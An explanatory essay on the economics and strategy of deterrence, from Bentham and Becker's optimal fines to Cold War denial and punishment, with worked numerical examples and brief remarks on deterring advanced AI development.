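# Deterrence pricing: how raising the expected cost of an action changes what people, companies and states do

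## What does it mean to say that deterrence puts a price on an action?

Deterrence is the attempt to persuade an actor not to do something by making the expected result of doing it worse than the result of holding back. A speeding fine is meant to work this way, and so is a nuclear-armed state's threat to retaliate if another state attacks it. The driver can still speed and the other state can still attack, but each can expect a worse result from doing so. In this sense, deterrence puts a price on an action. Unlike an ordinary price, it is imposed only with some probability, and the deterrer would rather never impose it.

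The idea developed in criminal law. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), Beccaria, an Italian writer on law and economics, held that a punishment is severe enough once the harm it does the offender exceeds the good the offender expects from the crime, taking into account the certainty of punishment and the loss of the gain. He called anything harsher tyrannical. The first rule of punishment in the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) is that it must outweigh the profit of the offence. Bentham added that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain or more distant in time. In *The Rationale of Punishment* he used figures to show this. If a crime brings in £10 and is punished half the time, a £10 penalty deters only as much as a certain loss of £5, so it must rise to £20 to match the profit.

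Economists left the subject nearly untouched until the late 1960s. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offenders as people making an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The penalty is a price that convicted offenders pay and the others escape. (Becker's larger aim was to find the mix of policing and punishment that costs society least, which is a separate problem.)

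Cold War strategists had meanwhile reached much the same view from another direction. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, looked for rational criteria for balancing deterring attacks against defending against them once they come. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), analysed the power to hurt as a form of bargaining power. Scholars have since extended the theory to terrorism, and Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a new wave of work emerging on cyberspace and AI.

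### The deterrence condition

In the simplest case, an actor can either act or hold back. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, argues that to deter the actor, the threatened sanction must bring the expected value of defiance below that of compliance. Six quantities are enough to express this condition.

On the side of acting, B is what the actor gains if the action succeeds and q is the chance that it does. The cost of trying is k, which the actor bears either way: money, effort, losses along the route. Then p is the chance of punishment and S its size. On the other side stands a single quantity, r, the value of holding back. For a would-be thief r includes the wages of honest work, and Becker noted that a rise in legal income should reduce crime for this reason. For a government, Schaub's list of what restraint might bring includes praise for being reasonable, an easing of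 tension and tangible benefits from whoever opposed the action. Deterrence succeeds when

qB − k − pS < r

Suppose an action is worth 100 to the actor if it succeeds, has an 80 per cent chance of success and costs 10 to attempt. The expected value of acting is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. If holding back is worth 20, the actor goes ahead when there is no threat, and the deterrer has to close a gap of 50.

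Punishment threatens to impose a cost after the act, which lowers the expected value of acting by pS. A sanction of 100 deters only if the actor puts the chance of suffering it above 0.5. At 0.4, acting is still worth 30, compared with 20 for restraint, so the sanction fails even though it is as large as the prize. Denial makes the act less likely to succeed or more costly to attempt. Used alone, it has to bring 100q − 10 below 20, which requires q below 0.3, or else raise k from 10 to more than 60. Reassurance makes restraint safer or more rewarding. Used alone, it has to raise r above 70.

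Each of these is a lot to ask of one instrument, but smaller changes add up. Suppose the chance of success falls to 0.6, the sanction of 100 is only 20 per cent likely, and the value of restraint rises to 35. Acting is now worth 60 − 10 − 20 = 30, which is less than 35, so the actor holds back, although none of the three changes would have been enough alone. The expected price, meaning the total amount the deterrer's measures take off the expected gain from acting, is 40 here. The rest of the incentive to hold back comes from the higher value of restraint.

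The formula applies the sanction to every attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If only successful attempts are punished, the term becomes qpS, and the sanction of 100 deters only if p is above 0.625. Confiscation is a sanction of this kind, because taking back a gain of 100 is a punishment of 100 that only successful offenders suffer. Bentham thought confiscation alone would be enough if it were certain, since nobody would go to the trouble of a crime knowing that they would lose the proceeds. He is right in this example, because if p is 1, the actor loses the 10 that the attempt cost.

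The value of restraint, r, can also be negative. Schaub describes an interpretation of foreign policy in which leaders act mainly to hold their own side together, and a leader who expects to lose office by backing down may give restraint a large negative value. If r is −40, the gap in the example becomes 110, which a sanction of 100 cannot close even if it is certain to be imposed.

The arithmetic also treats an even chance of losing 100 as being as bad as a sure loss of 50. That is fine if the numbers measure what outcomes are worth to the actor, but if they are sums of money, it fits only an actor who is indifferent to risk. Becker showed that for offenders who like risk, raising the chance of conviction deters more than raising the penalty by the same percentage, while for offenders who dislike risk, raising the penalty deters more.

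### Only the difference counts

The condition compares acting with restraint, so a cost that falls equally on both does not affect the choice. Suppose the actor expects the sanction of 100 with probability one half *whatever it does*. The value of acting falls from 70 to 20, and the value of restraint falls from 20 to −30. The gap is still 50, so the threat has made the actor's prospects much worse without giving it any reason to behave differently.

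The same reasoning applies when not acting lowers the chance of punishment without removing it. An actor that expects punishment with probability 0.9 if it acts and 0.6 if it does not should count only the extra 0.3, which is worth 30 against a gap of 50. An outside observer would see a nearly certain penalty as large as the prize, yet the threat fails to deter. Strictly, then, p in the condition is the *additional* chance of punishment from acting.

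Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book, that every threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes that standing still is safe. Schelling gave an example from his own family. He would hint that he would be terribly angry if his children misbehaved, but the threat failed when one child pointed out to another that their father was already angry.

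A threat can encourage the action it is meant to deter if the actor expects to be punished whatever it does. Schelling observed that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to do it quickly. In the running example, if the actor expects to lose 50 to an attack if it waits but only 20 if it moves first, waiting is worth −30 and moving is worth 50. The deterrer's threat has increased the advantage of moving from 50 to 80.

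The same rule applies to rewards. A payment the actor keeps whether or not it behaves raises the value of both options equally, so it does not deter. Money already spent doesn't count either, so k covers only costs still to come. Once an actor has paid 9 of the 10, the action is worth 79 to it rather than 70, and deterring it takes a larger incentive.

US military planners have accepted at least part of this. Their *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept*, which Schaub quotes, lists "encouraging restraint" alongside denying benefits and imposing costs. Schaub adds that scholars have not thought through the benefits of restraint very well, and r does tend to get less attention than S because threats are easier to count.

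### Prevention, compellence and taxation

Physical prevention takes the choice away. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling contrasts brute force, which has to overcome an opponent's strength, with coercion, which works on the opponent's motives. Force works on weeds and floods, which have no motives, but coercion needs a victim with something to lose, so threatening to crash into an unmanned vehicle has no effect. Prison can serve either purpose. A government that wants to keep criminals off the street measures success by how many are behind bars, while one that wants to frighten people out of crime measures it by how few have to be imprisoned.

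A wall may stop a burglary. It may also discourage the attempt by lowering the burglar's estimate of q, but only if the burglar notices it beforehand. Schelling also describes resistance that has no hope of holding but makes conquest cost more than it is worth. This is deterrence too, even though the fighting has already begun.

Compellence is Schelling's word for forcing an actor to do something, or to stop something it has already begun. It is usually harder than deterrence. Someone who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat and can sit there indefinitely, because the other driver must decide whether to collide. To make a parked car move, a driver has to start driving at it. A compellent threat therefore needs a deadline, and it must define how far the other side has to go to satisfy it.

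The condition helps to show why an actor is harder to stop once it has started. Its costs are already sunk, so in the running example continuing is worth the full 80. Stopping has also become a visible surrender. Schelling notes that the American bombing of North Vietnam could increase Hanoi's desire to comply while also raising the cost of being seen to comply. If the humiliation lowers the value of stopping by 25, to −5, the gap between continuing and stopping is 85, compared with a gap of 50 before the actor started. A sanction of 100 that would have worked at a probability just over 50 per cent now needs a probability above 85 per cent.

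Schelling uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to illustrate the shift from deterrence to compellence. American warnings failed to keep Soviet missiles off the island, so President Kennedy then had to get them removed. The naval blockade he chose restored some of the advantages of deterrence, because once the ships were in place, the Soviets had to make the next move.

A tax uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose. If the action in the example carries a charge of 40 that is certain to be collected, acting is worth 30, so the actor pays and goes ahead, which is an acceptable result for whoever set the tax. A charge of 60 would stop the action, just as a penalty would. Becker distinguishes two aims of punishment. If deterrence were all that mattered, society could make conviction nearly certain and set the penalty above the offender's *gain*. To make the punishment fit the crime,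 it would set the penalty equal to the *harm* done to everyone else. A charge equal to the harm allows any act that is worth more to the actor than the damage it causes. Economists who favour such taxes regard this as a merit, but someone trying to deter murder wants to prevent it however much the killer would gain.

Anglo-Saxon law set fixed fines for killing: 200 shillings for a peasant, six times as much for a nobleman and thirty-six times as much for the king. Bentham objected that the fine stayed the same however much the killer stood to gain, so anyone who expected a large enough profit could treat it as the price of the crime. A fine that offenders budget for in this way is in effect a tax.

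### Beliefs about costs

Every symbol in the condition stands for something the actor believes. In the chapter of *The Rationale of Punishment* on the expense of punishment, Bentham separated a punishment's real value, the suffering it inflicts, from its apparent value, the suffering a tempted person believes it would inflict. Only the apparent value affects conduct. A state that punished every offender in secret would deter almost no one, though the offenders would suffer just as much. Bentham wrote that if hanging a man in effigy frightened people just as well, it would be folly or cruelty ever to hang a real one.

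So a threat that is large enough to deter can still fail if the actor underestimates the chance of the sanction. Suppose acting brings a gain of 70, holding back is worth 20, and the true chance of the 100 sanction is 0.6. If the actor puts that chance at 0.3, it expects 40 from acting and goes ahead, but gets only 10 on average. If the two probabilities are reversed, the actor holds back, although acting would have brought 40 on average. Lonergan says the effect of threats between states is in the eye of the beholder. The formula takes the actor's estimate as given and doesn't explain how a deterrer makes a threat believable, which is the problem of credibility.

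Beliefs about an adversary's intentions can also be wrong. Schaub describes Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba as an attempt to deter an American invasion he believed was coming. Schaub counts this as the damaging mistake of trying to deter an adversary that was not inclined to act, which can provoke the adversary instead of restraining it.

The condition also needs an identifiable act and someone deciding whether to commit it. American doctrine makes the same assumption, covering deliberate decisions but not accidents or automatic responses. Lonergan doubts that developing a future superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would count as an identifiable act. A state cannot easily threaten to respond to a capability it cannot describe or a threshold it cannot reliably detect. And if governments generally expect such a system to bring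 an enormous strategic advantage, B may be too large for any available threat to offset. Lonergan allows that credible threats to data centres, their energy supply or their access to advanced chips might still shape a rival's calculation.

An older objection is that people in the grip of passion do not calculate. Bentham replied that everyone calculates, though some less exactly than others, and he would not exempt even madmen. He added that greed is the passion that most leads people to calculate, so the law should work best where money is the motive. He offered no measurements to support his claim about everyone. Becker's theory assumes only that people respond on the whole when benefits and costs change, without requiring perfect knowledge or very fast arithmetic.

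## How large does a penalty have to be?

A threatened penalty deters an actor once pS exceeds their net gain, which is how much better off they would be acting than holding back if there were no threat (50 in the running example). But a government sets one penalty for thousands of people whose gains differ, and it has to pay for the police, courts and prisons that enforce it. So it must also decide how much deterrence is worth paying for, which is the question Becker built his 1968 model to answer.

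### Becker's model

The model starts with the supply of offences: the total number, N, falls when p or S rises.

Offences cost society in three ways. They harm other people, and Becker subtracts the offenders' own gains from that harm to get the net damage, D. Catching and convicting offenders costs C, which grows with the number of offences and with the share of them that end in conviction. And punishing people has a cost of its own. A fine costs society almost nothing, because somebody else receives the money that the offender loses. A prison term takes away the offender's earnings and freedom, and it also uses up guards and buildings. Becker captures the difference by multiplying the offender's loss by a factor, m, which is 0 for a fine and more than 1 for prison. The total loss is

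L = D(N) + C(p, N) + m × pSN

and the state chooses p and S to make it as small as possible.

Suppose a 1 per cent increase in prison sentences would cut offences by more than 1 per cent. Longer sentences would then reduce the harm from crime, the cost of enforcement and even the total time that offenders spend in prison, so the state should lengthen them at least until a further 1 per cent increase prevents less than 1 per cent of offences. Raising the probability of punishment, p, costs more because it takes extra police and court time, so it is worthwhile only where a given percentage rise in p deters more than the same percentage rise in the sentence, S. Offenders who like risk respond in this way, so Becker concluded that sensible policy keeps p and S in a range where offenders are, on balance, risk lovers. In that range they earn less on average from crime than they could from legal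 work, and they accept this because they enjoy the gamble.

Becker also pointed out that when the state can choose both the chance of conviction and the severity of punishment, a more harmful offence usually justifies raising both. Bentham's rule that punishment should be harsher when it is less certain is right when the state cannot change the chance of conviction. Becker's figures for American felonies in 1960 fit his argument, although he warned that the conviction rates could contain large errors. Courts convicted someone for about 58 per cent of known murders and non-negligent manslaughters, compared with 11 per cent of known larcenies (ordinary thefts). Killers in state prisons served about 121 months before their first release, and thieves about 20.

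### Harm divided by the chance of punishment

The answer is much simpler if the penalty is a fine and p is fixed. Let G be the offender's net gain and H the harm to everyone else. Society comes out ahead when G is greater than H. The offender goes ahead when G is greater than pS. The two tests give the same answer for every offender if pS = H, so the fine should be

S = H / p

An act that does 100 of harm, with a 25 per cent chance of punishment, calls for a fine of 400. One offender in four pays 400 and the rest pay nothing, so the average payment is 100, equal to the harm. The expected fine of 100 deters somebody whose net gain before any fine is 50, but somebody whose net gain is 150 goes ahead, and society is 50 better off.

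If the offender owns only 200, the expected price falls to 0.25 × 200 = 50, even if the court orders a payment of 400. An offender with a net gain between 50 and 100 then goes ahead, although the act does more harm than good. To restore an expected price of 100, the state has to raise p to 0.5.

Collecting a fine also costs money, and the offender should cover that cost. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, give the example of a polluter who does $10,000 of harm, has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection, and costs the state $3,000 to fine. The right fine is $23,000, which is twice the harm plus the $3,000. It excludes the cost of testing the water, because the agency pays that whether or not this polluter pollutes.

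Actual penalties often fall well short of the rule. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, collects several American estimates. The tax authorities audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns in 1995 and usually added a penalty of 20 per cent of the shortfall, so somebody who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay about two cents. The expected fine for drunk driving was about $13, while the expected harm was about $48. Monetary sanctions on companies, excluding restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, averaged 33 per cent of the harm.

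### A tiny chance of a huge fine

If offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product pS matters to them. A 25 per cent chance of paying 400 deters as much as a 0.25 per cent chance of paying 40,000, but the second needs far fewer police. Becker saw that the state could therefore keep any level of deterrence while lowering p almost to zero, by raising the fine to match.

In theory, a severe enough penalty can deter people even when it is very unlikely to be imposed, an idea the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summed up as hanging offenders with probability zero. *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011) quotes his phrase and proves that the result also holds in the two leading theories in which people weight probabilities unevenly. It therefore doesn't depend on offenders correctly multiplying the penalty by its probability.

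Becker noted that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine harsh punishments with a low chance of capture. He suspected that governments were under political pressure to cut visible spending on police, and that harsher sentences seemed to make up for the smaller force.

He also saw that raising S could lower p, because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders facing heavier sanctions work harder to avoid detection. They still think that fines in many areas are so small that a government could double them, cut enforcement spending and deter as much as before. That seems right for parking tickets, but the approach runs into trouble when the fine has to be large relative to what the offender owns.

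### Offenders who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms that owe more than they have, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. An injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. In the deterrence condition, S therefore cannot exceed the actor's assets.

Because of this, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even though it would not build one if it had to bear the full loss. It may also spend too little on the plant's safety.

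The legal rule has some effect on whether an injurer with few assets takes care. Under strict liability, an injurer pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and cuts the chance of an accident that would do 1,000 of harm from 10 to 5 per cent. The precaution reduces expected harm by 50. Under strict liability, a firm with assets of only 60 saves 5 per cent of 60, or 3, by taking the precaution, so it doesn't take it. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the firm from liability. This removes a 10 per cent chance of losing 60, which is worth 6, so the firm takes it. Shavell proved that negligence generally leads injurers to take care at lower levels of assets than strict liability does, although a firm with few enough assets will be careless under either rule.

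Judgment-proof injurers have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If the owner of $30,000 insures against the whole $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium covers losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. If the state makes insurance compulsory, the premium reflects the full expected harm, and the electricity company builds its plant only if the plant is worth the risk. But the company may not run the plant safely if the insurer can't observe its precautions. In Shavell's example, a company worth $200 million has to carry $1 billion of cover, and the insurer can't tell how well it trains its operators. The company then has less reason to train them than it had without insurance, when its own $200 million was at stake.

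Requiring a minimum level of assets is blunter. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has an expected harm of only about $100,000, because accidents are unlikely. Requiring owners to have $2 million would shut out some who could and would pay for the expected harm. In a later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell again found that asset and insurance requirements can both improve decisions about risk but can also keep out people with few assets who ought to take part.

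The state can also penalise the dangerous act instead of waiting for the damage. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard storage tank with a 10 per cent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of harm. If the state is sure to catch the owner, a $10 million fine after a rupture and a $1 million fine for using the tank at all have the same expected cost, but many more owners can pay $1 million. This approach works only if an inspector can recognise a bad tank before it ruptures and someone can estimate the risk.

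Prison can deter people who can't pay a large enough fine. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a state should first set the fine as high as the offender can pay, because prison costs society more, and add a prison sentence only if the extra deterrence is worth that cost. They see this as the reason theft and robbery carry prison terms, because the harm is large, the chance of detection is low, and the people who commit these crimes tend to own very little.

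Differences in wealth also limit how far a fine should rise. If the state sets the probability of punishment at 0.5 so that it can deter people with assets of 200, a fine of 200 is enough for a millionaire too. A larger fine would stop acts that do more good than harm. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) concludes that the best fine is generally less than the richest people's assets, and may be less than most people's.

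### Risk and mistakes

Dislike of risk at first seems to help Becker's case for huge, rare fines, because a small chance of ruin frightens cautious people more than its average cost would suggest. Someone who owns 10,000 and values money by its square root, a standard way to represent caution, would find a 25 per cent chance of a 400 fine as bad as a certain loss of about 101. A fine of 10,000 would deter this person equally well with a probability of only about 0.5 per cent, and the lower probability saves police time. Becker, who counted a fine as a transfer with no social cost, concluded that caution among offenders strengthens his case.

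Polinsky and Shavell count the offender's anxiety as a loss. In the example, the average fine collected from each offender drops from 100 to about 50, while the offender feels just as badly off as before, so about half of what the offender loses now benefits nobody. If offenders are cautious enough, this loss outweighs the saving on police, and the state does better with a moderate fine and a higher chance of detection.

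A prison sentence twice as long may have less than twice the deterrent effect, because much of the punishment may be the shame of having been in prison at all, and because people give less weight to years far in the future. If so, rare long sentences deter less than frequent short ones, even if the average time served per offence is the same.

Court errors also weaken deterrence, because wrongful acquittals lower the expected penalty for breaking the law and wrongful convictions raise the expected penalty for obeying it. Polinsky and Shavell show that if the state investigates guilty and innocent people at the same rate, p, the effective probability of punishment is p multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. With harm of 100, p of 0.25 and an error rate of 10 per cent in each direction, the effective probability is 0.2, and the fine has to rise from 400 to 500.

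Court errors weaken the argument for the largest possible fine more when people are risk-averse. Law-abiding people usually far outnumber offenders, and all of them would live with a small chance of losing everything through a court's mistake. If people are indifferent to risk, errors do not overturn the argument.

The risk of convicting innocent people also limits how certain punishment can be. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) observed that an enforcement agency could easily catch most guilty people if nobody minded how many innocent people it convicted. He counted the cost of defending and compensating the innocent as part of the cost of enforcing the law.

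### Keeping something in reserve

Stigler also objected that a severe penalty for a minor crime gives the offenders it does not stop less reason to avoid worse crimes. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000. If the punishment for a minor assault is death, an attacker faces no greater punishment for killing the victim. Marginal deterrence means keeping harsher penalties for worse crimes, so that an offender still has a reason not to commit them.

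Lowering the fine for a lesser act can draw some offenders away from a worse one, but it also leads other people to commit the lesser act. Suppose two acts do 100 and 300 of harm, every offender owns 400, and the probability of being fined, p, is 0.25. The expected fine for either act then cannot exceed 100. If the state sets both fines at 400, someone who would gain 110 from the lesser act and 150 from the worse one chooses the worse one, because it leaves him with 50 rather than 10 after the expected fine. If the state cuts the fine for the lesser act to 200, that act leaves him with 60, so he switches to it, and a net loss to society of 150 becomes a net gain of 10. But someone who would gain 70 from the lesser act and nothing from the worse one, and who was deterred before, now commits the lesser act, at a net loss to society of 30. Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how many people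 there are of each kind. Polinsky and Shavell showed that some cut is generally worthwhile when the largest possible fine leaves the worse act underdeterred and every offender could commit either act.

The state can create the same difference by varying certainty, for instance by assigning more police to kidnappings in which the victim is killed than to those in which the victim is released. This is not always possible. A patrol officer watching a road can see both littering and dangerous driving, so the probability of being caught, p, is the same for both. If p has to be high enough to deter dangerous driving, the fine for littering can be modest.

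### Harm or gain?

One advantage of setting fines equal to the harm is that the government doesn't have to know in advance which acts do more good than harm. Becker gives the example of antitrust law. If agreements between companies to restrict trade always do more harm than good, fines equal to the harm will end them. If some agreements bring benefits larger than the harm, the companies will pay the fines and continue, and the fines will compensate the public.

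A penalty based on the offender's gain has to exceed G/p, so that nobody profits. With a net gain of 150 and p at 0.25, the fine has to be above 600, and the harm-based fine of 400 would not have deterred the act. Hylton (2005), in *The Theory of Penalties and the Economics of Criminal Law*, associates the harm standard with Becker and complete deterrence with the legal scholar Richard Posner, and argues that each has its place. In his view, penalties should deter completely when bargaining over something costs less than enforcing the right to it. A car thief, for example, could have offered to buy the car, so nothing is lost by deterring every theft. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, treats both standards as special cases of a general rule that the punishment should equal the net cost of changing the level of punishment just enough to produce one more crime. Depending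 on enforcement costs, that amount may be more or less than the damage the crime does.

People also disagree on moral grounds about whether an offender's gain should count at all. Stigler doubted that any society places a positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. If none does, the case for allowing some of these crimes disappears.

A penalty equal to the offender's gain can fail to deter if the court underestimates that gain even slightly. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, consider an act that brings the offender $1,000. If the court estimates the gain at $950 and sets the penalty at that amount, the offender still profits by $50 and goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A harm-based penalty can be far too low and still exceed $1,000. Polinsky and Shavell also calculated the effect of such errors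 for a million people whose gains and harms ranged from $1 to $100. Under a negligence rule, errors of up to a dollar in estimating each lowered social welfare by 32 per cent with gain-based liability and by less than 1 per cent with harm-based liability. Even with errors of up to $25 in estimating harm, harm-based liability lowered welfare by only about 4 per cent. They suggest adding a margin to the estimated gain, large enough to cover likely mistakes. With that margin, gain-based liability can be better than harm-based liability when lawsuits are expensive, because the sums in dispute are smaller.

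For harms that nobody can repay, the penalty should be based on the offender's gain, plus a margin. Becker accepted that no amount of money makes up for murder or rape, and he treated this as one case where fines alone are not enough because the harm exceeds what the offender owns. Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets and a product that could do $100 billion of damage. Even if a court were certain to hold it liable, the company could lose only $1 billion, a hundredth of the harm, and the money would come too late for anyone the product had killed.

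To stop the company, though, the state only needs to make the expected fine larger than the company's gain. If the company expects a net gain of $100 million and has a 25 per cent chance of being punished, a fine of just over $400 million is enough. But if the state fines the company only after an accident, the chance of punishment cannot be higher than the chance of an accident. If that is 1 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, ten times what the company owns. The state can avoid this problem by fining the dangerous act itself, because the chance of punishment is then the chance that an inspector discovers it. If the inspector discovers it half the time, any fine above $200 million is enough. If the inspector finds only one case in twenty, the fine must exceed $2 billion, which is again more than the company owns, so the state needs some other way to stop it.

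## How does denial differ from punishment?

A state that can't threaten a company with a large enough fine can turn to denial, for instance by restricting the equipment the dangerous act requires. Snyder gave the standard account of how denial differs from punishment in a January 1959 Princeton monograph, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, and developed it in his 1961 book. The central problem at the time was a possible Soviet invasion of Western Europe. NATO could try to deter it by denial, with troops able to stop the Soviet army from taking territory, or by punishment, threatening a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

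In the deterrence condition, qB − k − pS < r, punishment raises pS, while denial lowers q or raises k. Chip export controls and threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects are both forms of denial. The Australian navy's Sea Power Centre (2025) quotes a 1960 definition in which denial removes the attacker's gains and a current one in which it makes the act unlikely to succeed. These are equivalent in the condition because reducing either B or q lowers qB.

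In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita describes the contrast Snyder drew in his 1959 monograph. A defender is likely to use its denial forces, and an attacker can estimate the damage they would do fairly easily, but that damage is limited. A nuclear reprisal would do enormous damage, but the defender may hesitate to order it, and the attacker cannot easily estimate how much it would suffer.

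Snyder accepted that the line between denial and punishment is not absolutely sharp. An army that stops an invasion also kills invaders, and the same missile can hit a tank column or a city. In the condition, losses the attacker suffers on the way to the objective belong in k, and losses the defender inflicts afterwards belong in pS.

### When the prize is very large

The actor in the running example (q of 0.8, k of 10, r of 20) wants a prize of 100. Suppose a second actor is identical except that its prize is 10,000.

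| | Prize of 100 | Prize of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting with no threat | 70 | 7,990 |
| Denial alone works if q is below | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Punishment alone works if pS is above | 50 | 7,970 |

Denial alone deters only if q, the chance of success, is below (k + r)/B. Because k + r stays at 30 as the prize B grows, the highest chance of success a defender can tolerate falls in inverse proportion to the prize. A defence that cuts q from 0.8 to 0.25 stops the first actor, but the action is still worth 2,490 to the second. Even a defence that defeats 99 attempts in 100 leaves it worth 90 to the second actor.

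Punishment subtracts the same amount from an actor's expected gain whatever the size of the prize, B, so a sanction of 100 that is certain stops the first actor but hardly matters to the second. The imperfect defence takes far more (5,500) off the second actor's expected gain. However, the deterrer can sometimes scale a punishment up to match the prize. A sanction of 16,000 at even odds would stop the second actor, provided that the actor has 16,000 to lose and believes the deterrer is willing to take it. Threats of that size tend to be dangerous to whoever carries them out, which lowers p. If the second actor sees only a 5 per cent chance of a sanction of 100,000, the expected sanction is 5,000 and the actor goes ahead.

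As with the smaller prize, measures that fail alone can succeed together. If a defence lowers q to 0.05, the second actor's action is worth 490, and an even chance of losing 1,000 is then enough to deter it. Alex Wilner and Andreas Wenger, who edited *Deterrence by Denial* (2021), reach the same conclusion. In a passage that appears in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a review of the book in *per Concordiam*, they warn that a highly motivated challenger may attack even when failure is likely, which is why strategists often link denial to punishment.

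A nuclear standoff combines them automatically. In the version in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike costs I and wins a prize V if it destroys the other side's arsenal, which happens with probability π. If it fails, the attacker suffers retaliation worth D. Striking pays only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I at 10, D at 1,000 and π at 0.5, the prize has to exceed 1,020. Doubling D raises that threshold to 2,020. Hiding the missiles well enough to cut π to 0.1 instead raises it to 9,100, because a strike is then less likely to succeed and more likely to bring retaliation. The paper contrasts this with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities). In its model of that race, a disaster would hit a player that waits as well as one that deploys, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect how large a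 prize makes deployment worthwhile.

### Dividing a budget

Few defenders can afford as much denial and punishment as they would like. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) analyzes how a defender should split a fixed military budget between denial forces, such as tanks and destroyers, and punishment forces, which threaten the aggressor's civilians. The aggressor sees the split and decides whether to fight. The defender is unsure how much the aggressor values peace, so it can make an attack less likely but cannot rule one out.

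In Nakao's model, each unit of punishment adds the same amount to the aggressor's costs. Denial instead increases the defender's chance of winning the war, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as denial forces grow, because the stronger side in a battle has a disproportionate advantage. In Nakao's numerical example, the aggressor has denial forces of 2 and the defender's chance of winning is D³/(D³ + 8), where D is the defender's denial forces. That chance is one in nine when D is 1, one in two when D is 2, and eight in nine when D is 4.

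With these figures, a defender with 1 unit of money should spend it on punishment, which gives a 20 per cent chance of peace, compared with 11 per cent from denial. A defender with 2 units should spend both on denial, which gives a 50 per cent chance rather than 40. Denial alone is best for budgets between 1.51 and 2.86 units. Beyond 2.86, extra money does more good if spent on punishment, so a defender with 4 units should spend 2.86 on denial and the rest on punishment. That gives about a 97 per cent chance of peace, compared with 89 per cent from denial alone.

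Nakao's examples are North Korea and terrorist organisations for punishment only; Germany, Italy and Japan for denial only; and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council for both. The examples fit loosely. Germany, Italy and Japan also have an American nuclear guarantee, which the model leaves out because, as Nakao acknowledges, it covers only two parties.

A larger simplification is that the model assumes punishment always follows an attack. If the aggressor sees only a 50% chance of punishment, each unit of punishment deters half as much, and in Nakao's example the range in which denial alone is best widens to between about 0.94 and 3.65. Doubt about the defender's will to punish therefore strengthens the case for denial, unless the defender is too weak to have any chance of holding its ground.

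### The case for denial

A defender who threatens punishment must decide again whether to carry it out once the attack has succeeded. Retaliating then will not undo the attack and may bring a further blow in return. Forces used for denial fight while there is still something to save. This is the main reason, according to the Sea Power Centre, that leading theorists regard denial as inherently more reliable.

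Threats of punishment can lose credibility, as NATO's history shows. The United States announced a strategy of massive nuclear retaliation in January 1954, when the Soviet Union could not deliver a nuclear weapon to the American mainland. Soviet long-range bombers and the launch of Sputnik in 1957 changed that, and Europeans began to doubt that an American president would risk American cities for theirs. In December 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response", under which it would meet an invasion with conventional forces first and escalate if they failed.

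Denial also leaves the attacker to decide whether to widen the war. In *State of (Deterrence by) Denial*, Gallagher (2019), then a Republican member of the US Congress, worries about a rival that seizes territory quickly and then dares the United States to take it back. If American strategy depends on punishment, the United States has to escalate and bear the blame for it. If American forces can block the seizure, the rival has to escalate or give up. But Gallagher quotes Snyder's condition that denial is the more credible threat *if* the deterrer has strong denial forces, which the United States lacked during the early Cold War. Gallagher thinks the Soviet Union probably doubted that the United States could hold Western Europe but believed that Eisenhower would destroy much of Russia for taking it.

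Unlike punishment, denial works even if the defender never identifies the attacker, as the American political scientist Joseph Nye points out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). Many people blamed Russia for a large theft of data from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until American prosecutors traced it to a criminal gang. Good defences would have worked equally well against either. They also use up an attacker's time and money, which raises k. However, Nye expects some attacks by the military or intelligence agencies of major powers to get through most defences.

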